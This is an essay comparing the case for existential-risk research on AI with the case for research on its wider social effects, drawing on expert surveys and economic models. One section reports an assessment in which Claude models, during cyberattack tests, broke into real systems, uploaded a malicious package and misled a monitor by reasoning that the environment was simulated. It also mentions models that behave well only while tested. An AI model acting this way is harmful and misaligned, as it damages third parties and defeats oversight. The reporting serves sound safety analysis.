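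The order of the five risks means little, because their average severities differ by only 0.05 points and the 21.5% figure for dangerous capabilities has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. Average severity can also obscure a high chance of the worst outcome. AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones did not make the top five, but the experts gave this risk about a 17% chance of catastrophic harm, which was higher than their estimate for false information.

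Saeri and colleagues got another ranking when they asked each member of the same panel to choose the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), concentration of power (23.5%), and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but 20th by severity.

### What the panel meant by "catastrophic"

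An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something such as democracy or privacy. Losing a million people, roughly one in 8,000, would be terrible, but humanity could recover from it, and more easily from losing $100 billion. The 21.5% is therefore not an estimate of existential risk.

The scale also puts very different outcomes on the same level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule, one of their examples of catastrophic harm, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The financial scale also has a gap, since "severe" losses stop at $10 billion.

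The low financial threshold may help explain why some of AI's wider effects scored so highly. The panel gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm even with pragmatic steps, and gave environmental harm 12%, the same as weapons and cyberattacks. Automation could cost workers $100 billion without killing anyone, whereas an attack with a biological weapon might kill millions. The panel expected AI to do great social damage, but its scores don't show that unemployment would be as bad as a pandemic.

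Another panel's forecasts differed greatly depending on how severe the harm was. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median forecast for a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people by 2050 was 5% if AI progressed rapidly and 1% if it progressed slowly.

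These experts also seem less pessimistic about the next few years than the Delphi panel. They gave a 25% chance that the smaller event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying 62% by 25% gives about 16%, which is less than the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the Delphi figure is a mean, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards, and it includes damage to democracy and other harms that are hard to price.

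### Should safety research get more priority?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 how much priority society should give AI safety research. The 2023 survey drew answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 70% wanted the research to have more priority than it did, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022.

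This is strong support for research on AI's risks, but not specifically for research on existential risk. The question defined safety research as any AI research aimed mainly at minimising risks instead of improving capabilities. Half the respondents saw an example about bias, and it made no difference to their answers. The question also didn't mention any trade-off with other research, which makes it easier to support more safety research.

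Another set of questions was more closely related to existential risk. Respondents read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that a very capable system may follow its instructions exactly and still produce a result nobody wanted. More than half (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think that working on it at that time was more valuable than working on other problems.

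O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The second criticism overlooks one of the survey's questions, which asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and 71% for worsening inequality. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came seventh. These results are largely in line with those of O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey.

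Their criticism of the forecasts is stronger, because wording had a large effect. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the date moved to 2116, although machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. The effect was smaller for questions about extinction. When asked about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, 47% gave a chance of at least 10%. That share was 51% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, even though the more specific event can't be more likely. But different people answered the two versions, so the four-point gap could be due to chance.

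No later AI Impacts results seem to be available. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked in July for newer surveys, and Grace replied that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. The next post on the AI Impacts blog, that October, answered questions about the survey's methods instead.

### Why do experts disagree?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found that their beliefs about AI were correlated. Those who thought of AI as a controllable tool also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. Those who expected AI to become an uncontrollable agent tended to think it would develop drives to preserve itself. These correlations don't show that experts fall neatly into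 two camps.

Field found that 77% of respondents agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", while 43% agreed that people generally overstated those risks. The figures add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a person can think a danger deserves serious work and still find the public warnings overblown. But a journalist could report that experts are worried, or that they aren't, by citing only one of the results.

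Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others overstated catastrophic risks.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Much of the correlation may have come from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms and are worried. People who already fear AI also have more reason to read about its dangers. Field randomly assigned people one of four short texts to read, three of which warned about AI or other new technologies, and their opinions barely changed. One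 short text may be too little to change anyone's mind, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

### Why the results can all be true

A researcher might be almost certain that AI will spread misinformation and think there is a 5% chance that it will cause human extinction. If a survey asked for their one main worry, they might well write "misinformation", and their 5% estimate for extinction would fit the AI Impacts results. They might still want the next research grant to go to preventing extinction, because it would be so much worse, or to reducing bias, because researchers know how to make progress on it.

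The 3.4% also includes only people whose main worry was existential risk, so it is weak evidence of how many researchers take that risk seriously. If all 3,718 people in the UCL survey had ranked it second, the figure would have been 0%. The AI Impacts survey let people express concern about as many scenarios as they liked. For each of the 11 scenarios, more than 30% of respondents said it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

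Setting a research budget also requires knowing whether more research would help and how much others are already doing. Saeri and colleagues point out that they asked about the size of each risk but not about how easily anyone could reduce it. *Expert Survey* (2025) does consider tractability, meaning how feasible progress is. Experts scored each research area by multiplying its importance by its tractability, for a maximum of 25 points. Forecasting AI capabilities came first, and six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. But all the options were in AI reliability and security, so the ranking doesn't show whether those experts would rather have funded research on wages or schools.

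The UCL researchers clearly favoured healthcare and education over military uses when asked about government funding for different areas of AI, but that question compared uses of AI, not kinds of risk. None of these results come from asking experts to divide a fixed research budget between existential risk and wider effects, which is the most important question for the balance between the two.

### Who answered?

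The response rate was 7.6% for the UCL survey, 15% for AI Impacts in 2023 and about 10% for Field. The results could be misleading if the people who replied had unusual opinions, but the effect would have to be large to change the main findings. If researchers whose main worry was existential risk were only half as likely as others to answer the UCL survey, their true share would be 6.6% instead of 3.4%, still below misinformation. If supporters of more safety research were twice as likely as others to answer the AI Impacts survey, their true share would be 54% instead of 70%, still a majority.

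Grace and colleagues paid respondents and revealed little about the subject in advance, which should have reduced bias in who responded. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so activists did not dominate the sample. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both major donors to AI safety, funded the research.

The Delphi panel is a much more selective group. Some members nominated themselves and others joined through colleagues, and 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Members rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so their answers were informed, but people who choose to work on a danger usually take it more seriously than others do. Only 66 people claimed expertise in inequality and unemployment, and only 34 in environmental harm.

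AI researchers understand the technology but aren't necessarily experts on its effects. A specialist in computer vision may know no more than other educated people about labour markets, elections or pandemics. None of the four main surveys sampled economists as a group, even though economists have the best tools for judging how automation affects jobs.

These surveys are also dated. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the UCL survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The AI Impacts survey is older still. In 2024, researchers who took AGI seriously were more likely to name existential risk, so the 3.4% might well be higher if the UCL team repeated the survey today, though worries about jobs might have grown just as much.

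## What is the case for giving existential-risk research priority?

None of the surveys included a question about how experts would divide a research budget, so the case for putting existential risk first rests on argument. One argument is based on the harm to everyone who might ever live, and another on the harm only to people alive today. In both, the value of the research is the size of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that research prevents it, and most of the dispute is about what numbers to use.

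### The value of the whole future

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of humanity, even though it would kill only slightly more people, because nobody would live afterwards. The philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks others have exaggerated the value of preventing extinction, retells the example in *High risk, low reward*.

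Bostrom put numbers on the loss in 2013, in the same paper that counted publications on dung beetles. Suppose a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save, on average,

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

or 100 million. Ord added that the risk is far from tiny. In *The precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at one in six, with AI alone contributing about one in ten. If Bostrom and Ord are both right, hardly any other cause could compete.

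The argument assumes that it is a great loss if future people never exist. Many people reject this because they think it matters that people who exist have good lives, but not that there should be more people. They can still regard extinction as terrible for everyone it kills, and they may mourn the end of art, science and every unfinished project. But they would not consider the loss astronomical, because that depends on counting the future lives.

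Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, grants the assumption but disputes Bostrom's arithmetic. The future Bostrom describes requires humanity to survive ten million centuries. For even a one in 100 million chance of that, the risk of extinction must stay below about two in a million per century. If the risk today is one in six, it would have to fall by a factor of almost 100,000. The reduction that looks tiny in Bostrom's calculation is therefore enormous, and people alive now have little control over the risks of distant centuries.

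In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad asks what it is worth to reduce the risk in this century only. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive only about four more centuries (0.8 / 0.2). Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% raises the chance of surviving it by two percentage points, and surviving it is worth five centuries, this one and the four expected to follow:

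0.02 × 5 = 0.1 centuries

A tenth of a century of human life is worth a great deal, but not an astronomical amount. A higher estimate of the risk doesn't increase that value. If the risk were only 2% in every century, cutting this century's risk by the same proportion, to 1.8%, would also be worth a tenth of a century, because the reduction would be smaller in percentage points but would protect a longer future.

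The result changes if the present is unusually dangerous and the risk will soon fall, which supporters of this idea call the "time of perils". If the risk stayed at 20% for two centuries and then dropped to 0.1%, the same cut would be worth 16 centuries. It would be worth 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasted ten centuries, and only 0.1 if it lasted fifty. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to spend heavily on survival if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and should make the most of the time left.

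One suggestion is that existential risk would fall as societies grow richer, because they get less out of extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that most of the feared risk comes from new technology, not from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

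However, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by helping to manage every other risk, as too difficult to settle in one paper. Many people who worry about AI believe this, and their argument doesn't require them to be sure of it. Suppose this century's risk is 20%, with a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% per century afterwards and a 90% chance that it stays where it is. If humanity survives this century, its expected future is then about 1,000 centuries (0.1 × 9,999 + 0.9 × 4), so cutting this century's risk to 18% adds about 20 centuries in expectation. A reply to Thorstad, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, makes a related point by quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years.

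One of Thorstad's other two corrections is for background risk, because saving humanity from one danger is worth less if another is likely to destroy it soon. An earlier study estimated, in one of its three models, that a programme against biological catastrophes would cost between $18 and $50 for each year of life saved. Allowing for a total risk of 20% per century raises this to between $7,100 and $20,000. If we also assume the programme affects only this century's risk, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

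The other correction is for falling birth rates. If fertility settles at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, according to a projection that Thorstad cites. Reducing existential risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point would then save at most 300 lives instead of 100 million. Assuming a constant fertility rate for centuries is unreliable, particularly if advanced AI transforms society, but so is assuming a constant population for a billion years. The argument can survive Thorstad's criticisms, but its conclusion then depends on untestable guesses about the distant future.

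### Tiny chances of huge stakes

If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, a project with a one in 10¹⁶ chance of preventing extinction has the same expected value as saving one person for certain. Many people find this absurd. A standard illustration is "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but if you judge only by expected value, the stranger can keep raising the promised reward until you have to hand over the wallet. *Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024) considers whether the case for addressing existential risk has the same flaw.

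For people who expect a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe, the risk isn't tiny, though the chance that one researcher makes the difference may be. One voter in a national election also has a tiny chance of making the difference, yet few people conclude that elections don't matter. The comparison works only if AI safety research as a whole has a real chance of reducing the risk. When someone justifies a project by a one in 100 million chance of success, no available evidence could distinguish that chance from zero or show that the project won't slightly increase the risk.

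### Counting only people alive now

The second argument uses the method by which American government agencies decide whether a safer road is worth the money, and it doesn't rely on the distant future or tiny probabilities. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists would then put the "value of a statistical life" at $10 million, which is close to the figures the agencies use.

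About 340 million people live in the United States. Cutting the chance that they all die by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth

340,000,000 × 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $3.4 trillion

Suppose a $10 billion research programme has a 1% chance of achieving this cut. Its expected benefit is $34 billion, or 3.4 times its cost. If the chance is only 0.1%, the expected benefit is $3.4 billion, or 0.34 times the cost, and the money would do more good elsewhere. The programme breaks even at a chance of about 0.3%. The decision to fund it therefore depends on telling a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance, which nobody knows how to do for a research programme.

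Shulman and Thornley give a more detailed version in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which considers events that would kill at least five billion people, more than half the world's population. Their proposed programme for the United States would cost under $400 billion over a decade and, they judge, would cut the risk of such an event by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, each facing a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, the programme would save more than 180,000 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of one agency's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

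Most of these inputs are cautious. With the more usual value of $11.8 million per life, a lower discount rate and the 0.5-point reduction in risk that they consider more realistic, the benefits come to over 20 times the cost. But the size of the reduction is a judgement. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a very large number of worlds like this one and consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. With their other inputs kept cautious, the programme would still pay for itself if it prevented a catastrophe in about one of every 1,600.

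Only a small part of the programme concerns AI. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, while most of the money goes to detecting and preventing pandemics. They point out that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves even if they only made another pandemic like COVID-19 less likely. There is no similar record of past AI catastrophes on which to base an estimate, so the calculation for the whole programme doesn't show that the AI part is worth its cost.

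It is also easier for a programme to pass a government's cost-benefit test than to be the best use of money. If the $10 billion programme protected all eight billion people in the world and had a 1% chance of success, it would save 80,000 lives on average, at $125,000 each. Thorstad cites an estimate that bed nets against malaria save a life for about $5,000. If only people alive today are counted, the research would need a 25% chance of success to match that. The argument therefore strongly supports government spending on existential risk, but gives weaker support to the claim that a donor can do nothing better.

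Shulman and Thornley prefer that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis rather than the argument from the whole future. That argument could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and voters would not accept this for long. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that funded everything that passed an ordinary cost-benefit test would reduce existential risk almost as much.

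### Economic models of how much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, turns the same idea into a budget. Americans gave up roughly 4% of a year's output during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. If AI carries a risk of at least that size, something similar might be reasonable. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

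s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of an average American's remaining years, divided by a year's consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk and a value of life of 180, the right-hand side is

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

so society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

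In the full model, the effectiveness of spending can change as spending grows. Jones's main case has a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, in which the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

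For the United States, 8.1% of GDP is over $2 trillion a year, more than a thousand times what the main AI safety donors expect to give in 2026. Researchers could not use nearly that much, so most would have to go to measures such as security, inspection or slower deployment. The model also gives future generations no weight. If Jones counts one future generation as large as today's population, the best share in the main case rises to 29.5%.

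The runs in which the best policy is to spend nothing are just as important. They occur when the risk is small or when money does little to reduce it. If Jones's other main assumptions hold, spending nothing is best when the risk is below about 0.24%. Cutting effectiveness to a fifth of its value in the main case also brings the best spending to about zero. The model shows how quickly the best policy changes from spending nothing to spending a great deal. But Jones assumes a range for effectiveness and doesn't measure it, so the model can't show that 65% is the true chance that large spending is worthwhile.

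Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a stronger conclusion, that the world is investing alarmingly little in AI safety. They ask how much risk someone acting for all of humanity would accept in return for faster growth. In most cases such a planner would pay a great deal to avoid extinction, and might refuse to develop the most powerful AI if some of the risk were unavoidable. The exception is when people's well-being keeps rising without limit as they get richer, so that a vast increase in wealth can make up for the risk of extinction. Even when the planner would pay a great deal for safety, this justifies more spending on research only if the research would reduce the risk by enough to be worth its cost.

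Refusing to develop AI has a downside too, because people would lose its potential medical benefits. In earlier work, Jones found that people might rationally accept quite large risks from AI if it also helped them live longer. This is a reason to favour research over a permanent ban, since successful research would let people have those benefits with less danger.

### How reliable are the estimates of extinction risk?

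Published estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity range from below 0.01% to above 95%. Growiec and Prettner explain how such different answers can arise by splitting the question into four. Will AI that can do all economically valuable work arrive? If so, will it take over the main decisions? If it does, will its goals conflict with human well-being? And if they don't at first, will the system be impossible to correct when something changes? Calling the four probabilities p₁ to p₄, the chance of disaster is

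p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

The result is 19% if each of the four probabilities is 50%, and 0.19% if each is 10%. Modest changes of opinion on four questions that nobody can yet answer could therefore change the result about a hundredfold.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, argued in 2024 that no government should rely on such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use records of past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one, but no comparable theory predicts how AI and the institutions that govern it will develop. Estimates of existential risk from AI therefore rest on the third way, personal judgement.

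Judgements of the risk vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting things such as elections, was 0.38%. Participants had months to study the question and persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

A good forecasting record doesn't show whose estimates of existential risk to believe, because someone who greatly exaggerates very rare dangers can look just as skilled as someone who doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are identical except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers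 or forecasters, which would raise estimates of the risk.

These criticisms are convincing, and the choice of forecast affects how much to spend. If a third of the experts' 3% risk falls within the next decade, the risk for that decade is 1%, as in Jones's main case. If half of the superforecasters' 0.38% does, it is 0.19%, and the optimal spending in the same model is zero. Quoting Jones's 8.1% without saying whose probabilities one accepts leaves out the most important assumption.

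But the objection has less force against research than against other policies. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with governments that restrict people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, based on a probability they can't justify. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A foundation that pays for safety research places a much smaller burden on people who disagree. It also can't avoid the question by refusing to name a probability, since giving nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or research is unlikely to help. If experts disagree by a factor of eight, a study that showed which group was closer to the truth could be very useful.

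### Where would one more researcher help most?

A large problem doesn't necessarily deserve the next researcher. Donors often compare causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the good done by solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases the resources, so a dollar makes more difference to a field with a budget of $1 million than to one with $1 billion. Jones's formula already includes the first two factors, scale as risk times the value of life and tractability as effectiveness.

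In a simple model of neglectedness, x researchers produce benefits worth a ln x, where a is the weight of the subject (its scale and tractability combined) and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of the number of researchers adds the same benefit, so early researchers achieve more than later ones. The marginal value, or the good done by one more researcher, is a / x.

Imagine 100 researchers, ten of whom work on existential risk and 90 on wider effects, and give existential risk three times the weight. One more researcher is worth 3/10 on existential risk and 1/90 on wider effects, so the next researcher does

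(3 / 10) / (1 / 90) = 27

times as much good on existential risk. Only a factor of three comes from the importance of the subject. The other factor of nine comes from the small number of people already working on it.

It would be a mistake to conclude that everyone should switch. As people move, the advantage shrinks, and it disappears when

3 / x = 1 / (100 − x)

which gives x = 75. The best split is 75 researchers on existential risk and 25 on wider effects, in proportion to the weights of three to one. If 90 people worked on existential risk, the next researcher would do three times as much good on wider effects. Someone can therefore believe that existential risk matters more and still want to move researchers away from it.

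The model leaves out a good deal, including differences between researchers. A labour economist, for example, may have little to offer on deceptive AI systems. A new field may also need several people before it makes much progress, so the first few may achieve less than the formula suggests. The weights are the hardest part to estimate. If research on existential risk were 27 times less tractable than the example assumes, the two fields would be equally good places for the next researcher. A problem can be neglected because people have overlooked it or because experts have found nothing useful to do about it.

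Nobody knows how researchers are split between the two areas, because nobody seems to have counted the people who work on AI's wider effects. The growth of AI safety weakens the argument that existential risk deserves priority because few people work on it. McAleese estimates that the field grew from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. The logarithmic model implies that one more person now adds only 36% as much as in 2022 (400 / 1,100), if nothing else has changed. But AI has become much more capable since 2022, which may have raised both the risk and the chance of doing useful research on it.

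### Irreversible mistakes and lead time

People usually make technology safe by learning from accidents. If a bank finds that its lending model unfairly rejects black applicants, it can withdraw the model, compensate them and test the next one more carefully. The harm to those applicants may last, but society can try again, which it couldn't do after an existential catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner argue that people must therefore solve the alignment problem before an AI system takes control, since a misaligned one would resist correction afterwards.

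The irreversibility of an existential catastrophe is a reason to do some of the research before there is proof of danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence might come too late. But irreversibility alone can't justify unlimited spending. It makes a mistake worse without making it more likely, so an extremely improbable disaster could still deserve less money than a common harm that people can partly repair.

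Lead time matters because good research takes years. If researchers need ten years to develop a reliable way of controlling powerful AI and such systems arrive in five, a government that waits for a clear warning will act too late. Estimates of when AI will be able to do all economically valuable work ranged from 2027 to 2047 in the sources that Growiec and Prettner collected. In Jones's model, a society with 20 years to prepare should spend 10.2% of GDP a year and can reduce a 1% risk to 0.62%. With five years, it should spend 16.9% a year but can only reduce the risk to 0.78%.

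Those figures assume that a dollar spent in the first year does as much good as one spent in the last. Sceptics doubt this because researchers who try to control systems that don't exist yet may study the wrong designs, and a later researcher who can test the real system might do in a month what took them years. But some work, such as training researchers and finding out which methods fail, is hard to rush at the end. The sceptics' objection is strongest for research that depends on guesses about a distant technology, and weaker for research on current models if the dangerous systems turn out to be built in a similar way.

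### What real failures show

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. In each test, a model had to find hidden information by attacking a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence otherwise. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence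 was unmistakable.

Anthropic identified two faults in the models, recklessness and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, worked with other AI systems or tried to avoid oversight. In one case, an unreleased model abandoned its attack after realising that the target was real, although it usually continued when researchers reran the episode. The models had been told to carry out a cyberattack, and they ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public products. The company was judging its own models, but it has given METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, access to investigate.

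These failures resemble the early steps of some extinction scenarios. A capable system did serious harm, without malice, while pursuing a goal that people had given it, and ordinary instructions didn't prevent it. Unlike in the later steps of those scenarios, no model tried to gain lasting power or resist being switched off, and people regained control without difficulty. People who think of AI as an unreliable tool and people who fear an AI takeover would both have expected accidents like these, so the break-ins do little to show who is right about extinction.

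They are more informative about whether people would notice a dangerous model in time. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. One of its monitoring programs, which checks records afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the program to conclude that the environment was simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning, the program flagged about 50%. Newer monitors that can immediately stop a model caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them to detect escapes of this kind.

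The assessment also offers some evidence on whether research helps. Anthropic had developed exercises that reward a model for giving up when a task can't be done without breaking the rules. It left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. Researchers later took a copy of the model from halfway through training and trained it on a wider set of these exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy's average score fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released model averaged 4.1.

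The test used simulated situations and another AI model scored the results, but it suggests that researchers can reduce at least some dangerous tendencies before they cause more harm. The same exercises may not work on a far more capable system, and Anthropic describes making such systems reliably safe as an unsolved problem. One reason is that a model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Companies have commercial reasons to fix failures that embarrass them or endanger their customers, but less reason to pay for research on failures that might appear only in systems they have not yet built. Outside funding is therefore likely to add most to that research.

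## What is the case for putting the wider effects first?

People who would put AI's wider effects first usually begin with harms that have already happened, whereas the case for existential-risk research relies on estimates that nobody can check. Their arguments about measurement and justice would hold no matter how capable AI became. Their other arguments depend on predictions about how AI will develop and spread, and events in 2026 have tested some of those predictions.

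### Harms that researchers can already measure

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that the main concern should be the suffering that current or near-future technology can cause. For example, governments can use face recognition to track people, and biased programs can influence who gets a job. Researchers have documented such harms and proposed remedies, whereas forecasts become more uncertain the further ahead they reach.

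Measurement also shows researchers when they are wrong. The American company Epic sold hospitals a program meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This improved its test results but was no use as a warning, because the doctor already suspected sepsis by then. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay from April 2025. A developer who learns of such a mistake can remove the faulty input and test the program again.

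Quick feedback can make later spending much more effective. Suppose a donor divides a year's budget equally among ten methods, only one of which works. If the results show which one, the donor can spend all of the next year's budget on it instead of only a tenth.

Economists can gather evidence of AI's effects on work. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, cite a study that found weekly online freelance job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT came out, compared with posts for work that is harder to automate. The comparison makes it more likely that AI caused the fall, though fewer posts on a freelance site don't show that total employment fell.

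One objection to the argument from measurement is that a large problem can be hard to measure, so a donor who waits for good data may neglect the worst dangers. The wider effects can also be hard to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that research on the harms of social media remains inconclusive, because it is very hard to trace a social problem to one product. Only 3% of the papers in the Stanford review of AI in schools could test cause and effect. Some existential-risk research, however, gives quick results, as Anthropic's experiments with exercises that make a model less reckless did. Ease of measurement is therefore a good reason to fund studies that test a remedy, but a weak reason to fund the many conceptual papers on AI's wider effects.

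### Who bears the harm?

The argument from justice concerns whom AI harms and who makes decisions about it. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the race to build artificial general intelligence harms marginalised groups and centralises power, and that its leaders avoid accountability by talking about "safety" and benefits to humanity. They wanted researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can test those properly. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson wrote in the journal Science in 2023 that technologists should not be the only people deciding which risks count or whose values AI should follow.

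If a faulty program wrongly cuts off a disabled man's benefits, he has a claim against the government that used it. That claim stands even if the money for his appeal would save more lives if it went to asteroid defence. Adding up harms and benefits can hide his claim, because one person's loss is tiny beside the possible deaths of billions. People without money and lawyers have to live with bad decisions that others can often get reversed.

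The same inequality exists between countries. Hazra and colleagues point out that wealthy countries have most of the data centres and the companies that set the rules for AI. Poorer countries often lack digital records in healthcare and farming, so they have little local data for training AI systems. They end up buying technology that others designed for different conditions.

Supporters of existential-risk research can reply that extinction would kill the powerless too. It would also be an injustice for a few companies to have imposed that risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. Future generations have even less say than the poor do today, although philosophers disagree about whether people who may never exist can have claims.

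The man who lost his benefits has a claim against the government, but not obviously against a private foundation choosing between two research grants. The argument is therefore stronger for public research money, since governments owe their citizens protection from unfair treatment. It also supports enforcement at least as much as research. Once investigators have shown that a program discriminates, stopping its use will help more than another study. But someone who can't see why a program rejected them may never prove discrimination unless a researcher examines thousands of similar decisions.

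Neither the argument from measurement nor the argument from justice depends on AI staying weak. The advances of 2026 therefore do not undermine either argument, and may strengthen both if more capable systems make more decisions about people's lives.

### Should AI safety put workers first?

Hazra and colleagues want the AI safety community to treat the future of work as one of its priorities. They worry that automation will outpace people's ability to retrain, that the gains will go to the owners of a few companies, and that students who rely on chatbots will learn less. They also object to companies training models on writers' and artists' work without permission and then competing with those writers and artists.

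Many of Hazra and colleagues' proposals are policies, such as better unemployment insurance, retraining and a stronger role for unions. They also ask for research. They want developers of AI systems, and of the tests used to compare them, to consider what happens to the workers those systems might replace. They call for more reliable ways of detecting AI-written text, and for watermarks, which are hidden patterns that identify it. Companies have a reason not to add watermarks if customers might prefer a rival's unmarked text, so Hazra and colleagues want governments to require them.

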